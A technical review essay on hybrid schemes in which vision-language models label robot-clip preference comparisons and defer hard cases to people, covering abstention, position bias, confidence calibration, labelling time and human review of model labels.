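The published averages don't cover the same tasks at every distance. The soccer figures stop at 20 frames and the door-closing figures at 30, perhaps because those demonstrations were too short. The models abstained most on the door task, so leaving it out of the bottom row exaggerates the fall in abstentions. Between the last two rows, the published average fell from 48% to 28%, but on the two tasks with figures in both rows, it fell from 42% to 28%.

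The general trend still holds within individual tasks. On the drawer task, abstention fell from 61% at the smallest gap to 12% at the largest. But abstention and accuracy at the same gap can differ between tasks. At 6–10 frames, the models abstained on 88% of the door pairs and got all the rest right, while on the drawer they abstained on 62% and got 80% of the rest right. A similarity threshold that suits one task could therefore be wrong for another. The averages also combine five models, whereas a real scheme would probably use one.

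Demonstrations are easier to judge than the clips a robot produces while learning. A demonstration moves steadily towards the goal, so a large visual difference nearly always means a difference in progress. A learning robot might swing its arm across the table without touching the drawer, or open the drawer and push it shut again, so two frames can look very different and be equally good. The 99% accuracy at large gaps is therefore probably close to the best these models could achieve during the robot's training.

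Wu and colleagues also used labels from one of the five models, Qwen3-VL-8B, to train a real robot arm. It learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, using 500 to 720 comparisons per task. The arm's success doesn't show how many labels were wrong or whether the model abstained on the comparisons it should have.

#### Predicting abstention is different from predicting errors

SPEAR's selector, which estimates whether the VLM will answer a comparison, had a Brier score of 0.151 on the drawer task. Always predicting the average answer rate is a fairer baseline than always predicting 50%, which scores 0.25. If the models abstained on 29.6% of pairs, as in SPEAR's drawer run, the fairer baseline would score 0.208. The selector's error would then be about a quarter lower, a useful but modest improvement.

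The score covers only abstention, so a low score doesn't mean that the selector can spot wrong answers.

### Models that rarely abstain

Müller and Kudenko tested two small VLMs on images from expert runs, so the robot's behaviour was as clean as in Wu and colleagues' demonstrations. For each task, the VLM compared each of 100 images with every other in both orders, and also with itself, for a total of 10,000 comparisons. They checked the labels with the distance rule their scripted teacher used.

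Ovis2, the model used on Meta-World, never abstained on button pressing or window opening, so on both tasks it chose a winner in all 100 comparisons of an image with itself. It abstained on 98 of the 10,000 drawer comparisons and 26 of the door comparisons. Qwen3-VL-8B, tested on three tasks in a cluttered simulated kitchen, abstained on 6% to 7% of comparisons.

Müller and Kudenko report that each VLM abstained less on the tasks where it was more accurate, and suggest that fewer abstentions could indicate better labels. The pattern holds for Ovis2's four tasks but not strictly for Qwen3-VL's kitchen tasks. Qwen3-VL abstained least on turning on a stove burner, where it was 70% accurate, but it was 75% accurate on opening a microwave. Because the comparison is between tasks, it could help someone decide whether to use a VLM for a task, but it doesn't identify the wrong labels within one.

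#### Using a statistical test to force abstentions

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with a particular body height and tilt. They showed GPT-5 three frames from a reference video and three from each of two candidate videos, and asked it to choose the candidate closer to the reference. To make GPT-5 more cautious, they also let it answer "Can't decide", but they write that VLMs rarely choose this option.

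They therefore told GPT-5 to estimate the body's height and tilt in each frame and apply Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than random variation would explain. GPT-5 had to answer "Can't decide" if neither difference was significant. They tested this prompt on comparisons from two methods. The baseline drew its clips from a single policy. DAPPER trained several policies from scratch to get more varied behaviour and favoured pairs that a network predicted would be easy to tell apart.

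| Source of the comparisons | No label | Right when labelled | Wrong labels kept per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.9% | 61.9% | 202 |
| DAPPER | 23.6% | 84.7% | 117 |

The test made GPT-5 abstain on nearly half of the baseline comparisons but didn't remove most of the errors, and 38% of the remaining labels were still wrong. These errors probably remained because the test measures how much the estimates vary between frames. If GPT-5 overestimates one robot's height by the same amount in every frame, the estimates are consistent and the test treats the difference as real. With only three frames per video, the test can also miss a real difference and discard a label that would have been right.

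Choosing better comparisons helped much more. With DAPPER's pairs, GPT-5 abstained half as many times and gave fewer wrong labels, even though it labelled more pairs. The robot reached the target posture when trained on these labels, but learned almost nothing from the baseline's. The results are averages over five runs, and accuracy varied by 13 to 15 points between runs, but they match the pattern in Wu and colleagues' results, where the model abstains less and is right more often when two clips differ more.

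### What swapping the images reveals

Ovis2 chose the second image in 81% to 94% of the Meta-World comparisons. Müller and Kudenko asked about every pair in both orders, so their counts show roughly the effect of keeping only the labels that stayed the same when the images were swapped.

A pair can pass this test only if the model chooses the first position once and the second position once. On window opening, Ovis2 chose the first position only 639 times, so at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images could pass. At least 87% of the pairs would have to go to people or be discarded.

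The counts also put limits on the accuracy of the labels that pass. A pair that fails the test has one right answer and one wrong one, since the model chose the same position twice. If every pair had failed, Ovis2 would have given 4,950 right answers on window opening, but it gave about 5,470. The extra 520 must come from the pairs that passed, so those pairs had 520 more right labels than wrong ones. At most 639 pairs passed, so at least 91% of their labels were right. The table gives the same calculation for all four tasks, allowing for the few abstentions.

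| Task | Accuracy of all labels | Pairs that could pass the swap test | Accuracy of the labels that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | At most 39% | About 76% or more |
| Open a window | 54.7% | At most 13% | About 91% or more |
| Open a door | 48.5% | At most 23% | About 46% or less |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | At most 12% | About 39% or less |

Swapping works well for the window and fairly well for the button, but for the door and the drawer, most of the labels it would keep are wrong. On those two tasks, Ovis2 apparently misread the images in the same way in both orders. Müller and Kudenko suspect that the objects look too unusual, since the drawer is bright green and the door is solid black with an oddly shaped handle. A scheme that looks only at the model's answers can't tell these consistent errors from consistent correct labels.

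The errors that pass are probably also more harmful. A model that consistently prefers the closed drawer makes errors that add up. When a model always picks the second image, its wrong labels on similar pairs tend to cancel out, because Müller and Kudenko draw pairs in random order and the better clip is equally likely to come first or second. Such errors weaken the learned reward without favoring the wrong behavior, which may help explain why the robot could learn button pressing faster from labels that were 59% accurate than from a hand-written dense reward.

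Better prompts can reduce position bias before any swapping. Wu and colleagues found the same bias toward the later candidate when they used RL-VLM-F's prompt, and largely removed it by having the VLM analyse each clip separately before comparing the two. The bias also depends on the model and the images. In the kitchen tasks, Qwen3-VL picked the second image 40% to 56% of the time.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

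In the café study by Bu and colleagues, the robot waited on 22 of 108 clips because Gemini's five answers disagreed too much. An expert judged the robot's action right on 80 of the 108 clips, including 10 of those 22. On the other 86 clips, the answers agreed well enough for the robot to continue, and 16 of its actions were wrong (19%).

The second method, which looked for contradictions, made the robot wait on only 11 clips. Of the remaining 97 actions, 23 were wrong (24%). The method that deferred more clips had fewer errors among the rest, as we would expect from a useful signal. But with so few clips, the difference could easily be chance. The study also doesn't report how accurate the robot would have been without any deferral, so the benefit of either method is unknown.

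The 16 wrong actions show that one model can repeat the same mistake across samples. How much the samples agree also depends on which part of the answer a scheme compares. Bu and colleagues found that the five analyses could differ on a detail, such as a brief glance, while agreeing completely on the person's intention. A scheme for labelling robot clips should therefore count disagreements about which clip is better and ignore differences in the descriptions.

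### Stated confidence on other kinds of images

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had VLMs answer questions about images and state their confidence from 0 to 10. They used ten benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and logic, and compared the original Qwen3-VL models with versions trained with VL-Calibration, a method meant to improve confidence scores.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
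|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after calibration training | 0.116 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after calibration training | 0.081 | 0.768 |

Without the extra training, the stated confidence was badly calibrated and only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. In another comparison in the same paper, Qwen3-VL-8B did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.664, and InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.655. Wu and colleagues included both models among the five they tested on robot images, but they measured abstention.

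Qwen3-VL-4B behaved much like model A on A-OKVQA, a benchmark of questions about images that require general knowledge. It was well calibrated, with an ECE of just 0.022, so its average confidence almost exactly matched its overall accuracy. But its discrimination was poor, with an AUROC of only 0.584, so its confidence gave little indication of which answers were wrong.

#### Confidence that ignores the model's own reasoning

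Yang and colleagues then examined whether the model's confidence depended on the reasoning it had just written, which they call a "trajectory" (not to be confused with a robot's motion). They replaced parts of this reasoning with different text, hid it from the model, and searched it for expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

The stated confidence often barely changed after an expression of doubt. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it moved by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 78.5% of cases. Hiding part of the reasoning lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. Even after calibration training, the models were on average slightly more confident when they couldn't see their reasoning than when they could.

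This matters for prompts like RL-VLM-F's, in which the VLM discusses two images before choosing one. If the VLM writes that the gripper may be hiding the handle, a stated confidence of 9 out of 10 might not reflect that doubt. A scheme could instead search the discussion for expressions of uncertainty, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether these predict errors.

Calibration training nevertheless raised the AUROC to about 0.77, which would be useful for deferral. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could become well calibrated by learning how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty, without checking its reasoning on the particular question. Deferral would work either way, as long as wrong labels get lower confidence. But the benchmarks mix easy and hard questions of many kinds, whereas a robot task produces thousands of comparisons of the same arm and drawer. To rank those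 by how likely its labels are to be wrong, the model must detect when it has misread a particular image. Its AUROC within a single robot task could therefore be well below 0.77.

### Why filtering fails without an oracle

The filter that Ghosh and colleagues use in PrefVLM and ROVED did not significantly improve results without an oracle, because the reward model learns from the same labels it is used to check. How badly the filter fails depends on whether the label errors are random or systematic.

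Suppose the system has 100 similar pairs in which the arm partly hides the drawer, and the VLE mislabels 30 of them at random. A reward model that can't distinguish these pairs from each other will give the right answer a probability of about 70%. The right labels then have a divergence of $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ and the wrong ones $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$. A threshold of 0.94, the value for $\rho = 0.5$, separates them perfectly, so the AUROC of the reward model's probability is 1.

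Now suppose the VLE mistakes the arm's shadow for an open drawer and mislabels 90 of the 100 pairs. The reward model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 90%, so the 90 wrong labels have a divergence of 0.11 and the 10 right ones have 2.30. The same threshold keeps every wrong label and rejects every right one, so the AUROC is 0. At the next update, the reward model trains only on the wrong labels and becomes more confident in them. Once it gives the right labels a probability below 0.001, the filter flips them, and all 100 labels are wrong.

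Oracle labels can interrupt this process because the reward model trains on them whether or not they match its predictions. In the second case, the 10 right labels are the ones the filter would send to the oracle, which would confirm them. Each confirmed label would push the reward model away from the VLE's mistake. Outweighing 90 wrong labels would still take more than a few confirmed ones, which is probably why it helps that Ghosh and colleagues start ROVED with a batch of 250. Once the oracle's budget runs out, no new oracle labels can interrupt the process if the VLE consistently mislabels a new situation.

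## Can people answer the comparisons a model cannot settle?

People can answer some of these comparisons. Deferral assumes that people are accurate where the model is not, which is true when the model misreads something a person can see. The assumption fails when the images don't show the deciding fact or when neither segment is better. In the few experiments with real labellers, people often couldn't tell apart the segments that a learning algorithm prioritized for labelling.

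### Why a comparison can be difficult

When a VLM lacks the skill to read an image, asking a person reliably improves the label. In Müller and Kudenko's tests, Ovis2 apparently misread the bright green drawer, but a person would see at once from the same images which drawer was open.

If the arm blocks the camera's view of the drawer, a person who sees the same images as the model has to guess whether the drawer opened. Several people might make the same wrong guess, because they all expect a drawer to open once a gripper reaches its handle.

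If both drawers are open by the same amount, there is no right answer. Whichever clip the person picks, the label trains the reward model on a difference that doesn't exist.

Some comparisons that a model cannot settle are hard, meaning that a careful person could work out the answer, and others are ambiguous, meaning that the images don't support any answer. Papers tend to call both kinds hard. Separating them is more useful because more time or a more skilled labeller helps with a hard comparison, while an ambiguous one needs different images or an option to say that there is no winner.

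The signals used to decide when to ask a person don't distinguish these cases, since a VLM might abstain for any of the three reasons. ROVED's reward model, which uses the simulator's numbers, could also flag a comparison that a person can't answer from the images.

### What happened when people gave the labels

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained simulated robots on real people's answers. They first trained a reward model on data from earlier tasks so it could learn a new task from 100 comparisons or fewer. For each comparison, they chose the segments on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, measured by the standard deviation of the models' predictions.

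Many of these pairs looked identical to people. Late in training on a window-closing task, for example, PEBBLE selected two arm positions that were hard to distinguish. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip comparisons and drew more of the pairs at random, including the first half on the two Meta-World tasks.

One expert, who knew preference learning and the benchmarks, labelled all four tasks. For each task, the expert trained four policies side by side, two with PEBBLE and two with the few-shot method.

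| Task | Comparisons per policy | Time for all four policies | Average time per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a goal | 36 | 22 minutes | At most 9 seconds |
| Reach a target with a two-joint arm | 48 | 28 minutes | At most 9 seconds |
| Close a window | 64 | 45 minutes | At most 11 seconds |
| Close a door | 100 | 60 minutes | At most 9 seconds |

The last column is an upper limit because the times include waiting for the robots to train. Skipped comparisons count towards the totals.

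The expert didn't skip often and mostly agreed with the true reward. On the Meta-World tasks, the expert skipped less and agreed with the true reward more when comparing clips from the few-shot method than when comparing clips from PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because the pre-trained reward model led the robot to interact with objects, which made the clips easier to tell apart. PEBBLE never learned to close the window from the expert's answers, although it made some progress on the door.

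Three more users, all familiar with robot learning, labelled the reaching task. Performance held up well until a user's labels agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. That threshold is rough because it comes from a handful of policies. The study also included no novices.

#### Why disagreement selects near-equal segments

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, had people compare segments whose true returns, or summed rewards, differed by varying amounts. The closer the returns, the less often people's answers matched the true reward. Mu and colleagues also show why an ensemble's disagreement tends to pick such pairs. Suppose each reward model estimates every segment's return with a random error of the same typical size. If the true returns differ by $\Delta$, the variance of the models' predictions is approximately

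$$\text{Var}[P] \approx \mu(1-\mu)\Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}$$

where $t$ is a constant that grows with the size of the errors. The variance is largest when $\Delta = 0$. With $t = 2$, it is 0.125 for two equally good segments and 0.023 for two segments whose returns differ by 6. The models' errors are no larger for the equal pair, but a small error is enough to change which segment a model prefers.

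Mu and colleagues estimated the size of the problem with a scripted teacher that answers at random when two runs are too close to tell apart. In one test, they counted runs as too close if their returns differed by less than 30% of the recent average. On four simulated running and walking tasks, this teacher could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the pairs selected by disagreement. If half its random answers were right, 62% to 68% of its labels would be correct. That is below the 75% at which the performance of Hejna and Sadigh's robots began to drop, though on different tasks. Mu and colleagues also chose the 30% cut-off for the script rather than measuring what people can see.

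Their own method first has the robot learn a varied set of skills, then favours pairs of segments from skills with different expected returns. This raised the share of distinguishable pairs to between 29% and 48%, so the script was still guessing on most pairs. In a separate test, human labellers also found these pairs easier to distinguish.

Labellers in such studies often know the tasks well, so ordinary contractors may do worse. In *CLARIFY* (2025), a study of ambiguous comparisons, the researchers labelled 1.5-second clips themselves.

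Some answers that disagree with the true reward aren't mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people also consider the states in which a clip starts and ends. For example, one clip may end with the gripper hooked firmly on the handle, while in another the drawer moves slightly further but the gripper slips off. A person may sensibly prefer the firm grip even if the other clip has collected more reward. A study that checks answers against summed reward would count this preference as an error.

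### Can the selection rule favour questions that people find easy?

The information gain in SPEAR's score also appears in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), where a person answers the questions. The gain is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the person's uncertainty when answering, so it is highest for questions whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out that the formula itself favors easy questions, because an answer that is partly a guess gives the robot less information.

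*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) applies this rule to an ensemble of three neural networks. Mehta and Losey say it selects pairs on which each network is confident but the networks contradict each other. The table compares the rule with Hejna and Sadigh's measure of disagreement on three invented pairs.

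| Predicted chance that the first clip is better | Standard deviation | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, 50%, 25% | 0.20 | 0.13 bits |
| 98%, 98%, 60% | 0.18 | 0.18 bits |
| 95%, 95%, 5% | 0.42 | 0.65 bits |

If only the top two pairs were available, disagreement would select the 75–50–25 pair, on which no network is confident. Information gain would select the 98–98–60 pair, on which two networks are nearly certain. If the networks resemble the person, the person will probably have a clear preference on that pair too.

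But both rules rank the 95–95–5 pair highest, so they may often choose the same comparisons. The formula also uses the networks' confidence as a stand-in for what people can see. A network adds up its scores over a whole segment, so a difference too small to notice in any one frame can still produce a confident prediction. The formula would then rate a comparison between two clips that look identical as easy. A scheme could check for this by recording how often people skip the comparisons it rates as easy.

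The pairs that ROVED's filter selects should also be easy for people to judge, if the reward model's confidence that the VLE is wrong comes from a visible difference.

### How much time do the deferred comparisons take?

A person's effort is better measured in minutes than in queries. Suppose an all-human method needs 2,000 comparisons at 4 seconds each, and a hybrid scheme needs only 1,000. If the deferred comparisons are harder and take 8 seconds each, both methods take 133 minutes, and the 50% cut in queries saves no time. More generally, if a scheme cuts queries by a fraction $s$ and each remaining query takes $k$ times as long, the fraction of time saved is

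$$1 - k(1-s)$$

With $k = 2$, the 80% cut that Ghosh and colleagues report for drawer opening would still reduce the time by 60%. With $k = 5$, it would save no time.

The value of $k$ depends on which comparisons people label in the all-human method. If PEBBLE selects its comparisons by disagreement, they may already be difficult, and $k$ could be close to 1 or lower. To measure $k$, researchers would have to time the same people on both methods' comparisons for one task. The available figures are average times from different studies and vary widely.

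Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, had 12 people each compare 36 pairs of simulated pick-and-place runs. Each person took between 6 and 22 minutes, averaging 15.4, or about 26 seconds per pair. That is at least five times as long as Christiano's contractors needed, and close to the 30 seconds assumed in PRIMT. At this pace, 1,000 comparisons would take about 7 hours.

Much of the difference probably comes from the length and complexity of the videos. The contractors saw clips of one or two seconds, while Lyu and colleagues' participants watched a robot pick up a can and place it in a bin. These participants also had to decide what mattered. One first thought the robot must not knock the can over, then changed his mind after seeing it pick up a fallen can. Several participants lost concentration, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

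#### The form of the question changes the cost

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of labelling recordings of a robot folding towels. In one, annotators marked where each subtask began and ended. In the other, they labelled the change between two moments in a recording as progressing, regressing or stagnant. "Stagnant" works much like a tie. The five annotators labelled 100 samples per person in an eight-hour shift when marking subtasks, and 250 when using the three labels.

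This is 4.8 minutes per sample for subtask boundaries and 1.9 minutes for the three labels, so a sample is much more than a single comparison. It may be a whole recording, which lasted 74 seconds on average. If so, labelling all 972 recordings would take one person about 78 hours for subtask boundaries and 31 hours for the three labels.

The quicker labels also seem to have been good enough for training. The robot succeeded in 92.3% of attempts when Mao and colleagues used the three labels, compared with 78.5% for an earlier method based on subtasks. But the two methods also used different reward models, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

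The study shows that changing the question can reduce labelling time by 60% without reducing the number of samples. It doesn't show whether people could assign the three labels as quickly to recordings that a model found difficult, because the annotators' recordings weren't selected for that difficulty.

### Ties and skips

A tie teaches the reward model that two segments are equally good, while a skip adds no label. If the arm hides the drawer in both segments, the right response is to skip, because calling it a tie could teach the model that an open drawer is no better than a closed one. A tie is correct when both drawers are visibly open by the same amount, and skipping would discard that information. An interface should therefore offer "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate buttons.

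People use a neutral answer when they have one. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), 10 people compared clips of successful robot runs without knowing which of two methods had produced each clip. They answered on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 meant no preference. One method won 69.7% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those that weren't ties, so about 13% were ties. The share of ties could be higher among deferred comparisons if the filter tends to pick close pairs.

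Simulated experiments don't capture this well. The script in Lee and colleagues' B-Pref skips a comparison when even the better segment has earned very little reward, for example because the robot is flailing in both. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses this kind of rule, with a threshold based on the average reward. Hejna and Sadigh's users skipped when they couldn't decide, which can also happen with two good segments. A script that uses the true reward also never skips because an arm is blocking the view.

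Skipping takes time too. If people skip 20% of the comparisons deferred to them, collecting 1,000 labels requires asking 1,250 questions. People may also spend longest on the ones they eventually skip.

### Longer clips and other camera views

When the images don't show the fact that decides a comparison, a scheme can give the person more footage. A second camera might reveal the drawer behind the arm, and a longer clip might show whether the gripper kept hold of the handle. However, some facts don't appear in any video. Lyu and colleagues' participants said they would consider contact force and power use if they had that information, but they couldn't judge either by watching. One participant also missed a small collision between the can and the table.

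Lyu and colleagues built a labelling interface to help with these problems. It has buttons that jump to key moments, such as a collision or the robot releasing the can, each shown from the camera with the best view. It also charts the features that make a run unusual, presents clearly different runs before similar ones, and repeats some pairs to check whether people give the same answer.

In a test with 42 people, who each labelled 105 pairs, answers were more consistent with this interface than with a conventional one. It didn't significantly increase mental effort, but people took longer. The interface combined many changes, so it's unclear from this study how much the camera views contributed. Consistent answers can also be wrong, for example when a person overlooks the same collision every time.

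### Asking several people

If each person were right on 75% of the hard comparisons and their mistakes were independent, the majority answer of three people would be right 84% of the time. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree would give the same result with an average of 2.4 answers per comparison instead of three.

A majority vote doesn't help with ambiguous comparisons. If everyone is guessing, the majority is right half the time, no matter how many people vote. A vote also can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, as with a panel of models.

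People can also disagree because they want different things. All 12 of Lyu and colleagues' first participants prioritised either safety or efficiency, so two of them could see every detail of a fast, risky run and still disagree about it. A majority vote would hide that difference. Clearer instructions about what the robot should prioritise would do more to resolve it than a majority vote.

Repeated labels are probably most useful on a small sample. If people agree with each other but not with the VLM, the VLM probably lacks the skill to judge the pair. If they agree only after seeing a second camera view, the first view didn't show something important. If they still choose "equally good" after the second view, neither option is better, and the scheme can stop paying people to label such pairs.

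### Choosing the kind of question by its cost

Comparisons may not be the best use of a person's time. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a method that let a simulated robot choose among several forms of feedback while it learned to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. A person could approve or reject an action, correct it, demonstrate a safe one, or pick the safer of two. The method first chooses states where the robot still has the most to learn. It then selects a form of feedback based on how informative that form has been, how much effort it takes to give, and how likely the person is to reply, with a bonus for forms it has rarely tried.

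Corrections alone reduced side effects with relatively little feedback, but they require a person to watch the robot constantly. Choosing the safer of two actions was less effective alone and worked better when combined with corrections. One likely reason is that this format didn't allow ties, so if both actions were safe, the simulated person picked one at random and the robot marked the other as unacceptable.

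The same reasoning can help determine whether a hybrid scheme should show a second camera view. If either clip is equally likely to be better before the person answers, an answer that is right with probability $a$ provides $1 - \mathbb H(a)$ bits of information, where $\mathbb H(a)$ is the entropy of whether the answer is right.

| Question | Time | Right answers | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
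| Same view that the model saw | 8 seconds | 60% | 0.2 bits |
| Two camera views | 16 seconds | 95% | 2.7 bits |

These times and accuracies are invented, but they show how a question that takes twice as long can give about 12 times as much information per minute.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested their method only in simulation. They assumed that any feedback was immediate and accurate, and that each form of feedback had a fixed cost and a fixed chance of a reply. A scheme for deferred comparisons would have to estimate the time, the accuracy and the chance of a skip separately for each pair, because a person who can compare two open drawers in 4 seconds may be unable to compare two hidden ones.

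## Can people correct the model's labels instead?

People can correct a model's labels, and some robotics projects already prepare training data this way. So far those projects have labelled demonstrations by describing what happens in a recording, rather than choosing the better of two clips. Correction probably works less well for comparisons, because a reviewer has to watch both clips to check a label, which takes about as long as choosing the better one. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may also simply agree with it.

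### Three ways to check labels

Suppose a VLM labels 10,000 comparisons and gets 1,000 wrong. The scheme flags 2,000 labels as doubtful, and 600 of those are wrong. The other 8,000 look reliable, but 400 of them are wrong. The table assumes a person needs 4 seconds per comparison.

| Design | Labels checked | Time | Wrong labels the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every label | 10,000 | 11 hours | 1,000 |
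| Review of flagged labels | 2,000 | 2.2 hours | 600 |
| Random audit of unflagged labels | 200 | 13 minutes | About 10 |

A person would have to review every label to have a chance of catching every mistake, and would still miss some, such as those where the robot's arm hides the drawer. But the VLM saves no work if checking its labels takes as long as labelling from scratch.

Reviewing flagged labels is much more efficient, since three in ten of them are wrong. However, the reviewer never sees errors the model was confident about, so all 400 mistakes among the unflagged labels remain. Deferral has the same weakness because it uses the same signals to select comparisons.

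A random audit estimates how many of the unflagged labels are wrong, which a review of flagged labels can't do, but it corrects almost no labels itself. Doing both works well and would take about 2.4 hours here.

### Reviewing every label

In *SSC*, the study of two-armed robots, a reviewer checked every label that the panel of vision-language models proposed. The 2,357 labelled actions came from three recordings of each of 50 simulated household tasks in the BEHAVIOR-1K collection. The researchers evaluated 13 models, but the paper is inconsistent about whether all 13 or an earlier group of 10 cast the votes.

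The models disagreed with each other on 134 actions (5.7%). The paper doesn't give the total number of answers the reviewer changed, but the reviewer overruled the panel on 18 of the 21 actions it lists as hardest for the models. If those were the only changes, the reviewer checked about 131 labels for each correction. Checking only the actions on which the models disagreed would have taken about seven checks per correction.

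The models' scores suggest that this shorter review would have missed very little. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, differed from the final labels on about 20 actions, all among the 138 hard cases (the 134 disagreements and four actions on which answers varied between runs). Most of the other models show the same pattern, so the final labels for actions outside this group almost exactly match the models' answers. Either the models were right about those actions, or the reviewer accepted mistakes the models shared. Software had also settled some of these labels from the gripper's movements before asking any model, so agreement on them doesn't show how accurate the models are.

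All 13 models were wrong on six actions. Each time, the robot used both arms to open, close or push something large, such as a toolbox or a fridge. Because the models gave different wrong answers, people reviewing the disagreements would still have caught these errors.

Many of the disagreements were about definitions. Pushing and sweeping accounted for two thirds of them, often because it was unclear whether an arm that only steadies an object counts as taking part. A reviewer can't settle this by watching more closely. The paper gives the right arm as the correct answer for one fridge-opening action, but gives both arms in another list for what appears to be the same action.

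Researchers can also use human review to discard labels instead of correcting them. In *LA4VLA* (2026), people score every action segment that a VLM proposes, and the researchers keep only those rated at least acceptable. At least two people score 10% of the segments, to measure how consistent the reviewers are.

#### Errors in the existing human annotations

The SSC researchers also wrote a program that checks each finished sequence of labels against four rules. One rule requires an arm that picks up an object to release it later. Another requires the gripper to open or close during any period labelled as a release or grasp.

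The program flagged 31 of the 2,357 actions. Of these, 21 were real behaviour that the rules didn't cover, such as the robot hugging a box without closing its grippers. The other 10 came from errors in BEHAVIOR-1K's original human annotations, spread over five tasks. In one, the segment labelled as picking up a poster ended about 18 seconds before the robot grasped it, which is probably why the reviewer couldn't decide which arm had picked it up.

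*MobileEgo Anywhere* (2026), a project that records everyday activities from a head-mounted phone, found more errors of this kind. In its human annotations, 9.9% of neighbouring segments overlapped, and 63 segments had a duration of zero or less. The VLM's labels avoided these errors only because a program had already divided the video into separate pieces, which doesn't make the VLM's descriptions more accurate. The errors in the human annotations show that human labels need automatic checks too. For comparisons, a program could look for contradictions, such as a person preferring clip A to B, B to C, and C to A.

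### Reviewing flagged labels

*HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a system for recording demonstrations without a robot, using instrumented grippers that people wear on their hands. Simple AI, the company behind it, has collected more than 20,000 hours of recordings. One person would need about ten working years just to watch them all, so reviewing every label isn't practical.

A model drafts a description of each task and its steps, marks where each step begins and ends, and gives each label a confidence score. People then inspect a sample, concentrating on low-confidence labels and recordings that automatic checks have flagged. They correct the timing or wording, add missing objects, or mark a recording for removal. The system stores each label's history, including whether anyone reviewed it and what they changed.

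Simple AI claims that this keeps manual work low without sacrificing reliability, but its account of the pipeline doesn't give the number of labels people reviewed, the errors they found or the hours saved. It reports that about 96% of recordings are usable, but this figure measures whether software could reconstruct the hand movements and replay them in simulation, not whether the labels were accurate.

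The reviewers' corrections couldn't measure the model's overall error rate either. Because people concentrate on doubtful labels, they will probably find a higher error rate than the whole collection has, and they will see few of the errors the model made confidently. Checking a separate random sample would solve both problems.

### Is checking quicker than labelling?

Whether checking saves time depends on how much work it takes to write the label. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), annotators look for visual defects in artificial driving videos. Each label gives the defect's category, the frames where it appears and a box around it. A VLM drafts the labels, and the annotators accept, correct or reject each one. Accepting a correct draft avoids marking frames and drawing boxes by hand, so checking could save a lot of time.

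Correcting the model's labels saves less work when the labels are simpler. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators decided which emotions applied to short texts. Checking the model's labels took them about a third less time than labeling without them. The initial test covered only 40 texts.

In a much larger experiment, checking a model's suggestions saved no time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people choose themes for passages from community conversations. On the main dataset, people averaged 54 seconds per passage without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time.

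A preference comparison has only two or three possible answers, so the model's label saves the reviewer one click. Almost all the work is watching the clips. Correcting labels would therefore probably save less time on comparisons than on any of these tasks.

### Does seeing the model's answer influence people?

Schroeder and colleagues found that suggested labels strongly influenced annotators. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, even when the screen said that the suggestions came from an AI. In the version that highlighted the suggested labels in advance, full agreement among the five annotators rose from 8% to 38%. Agreement between reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

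The influence also made GPT-4 look more accurate than it was. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrong labels and missed ones, was 0.47 when measured against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. An audit in which people see the model's answers could underestimate its errors in the same way.

These were subjective judgments, so people may be less easily swayed when they can see the answer, such as whether a drawer is closed. The effect also isn't universal. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students rejected more than a quarter of the suggested labels and didn't become less critical as they went on. But *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that annotators who at first questioned a model's labels grew more comfortable with them over time.

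#### What to show the reviewer

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested what people should see when a model passes them a difficult case. An AI system at Google DeepMind checked 1,918 statements for factual accuracy. The researchers kept its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 statements. The AI was right on 60.5% of those 280, while the majority answer of several people was right on 71.3%. Using the majority answers for these statements raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

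Jain and colleagues then showed people different parts of the AI's work. Those who saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence worked better. People's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't fall when it was wrong. When several people judged each statement this way, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

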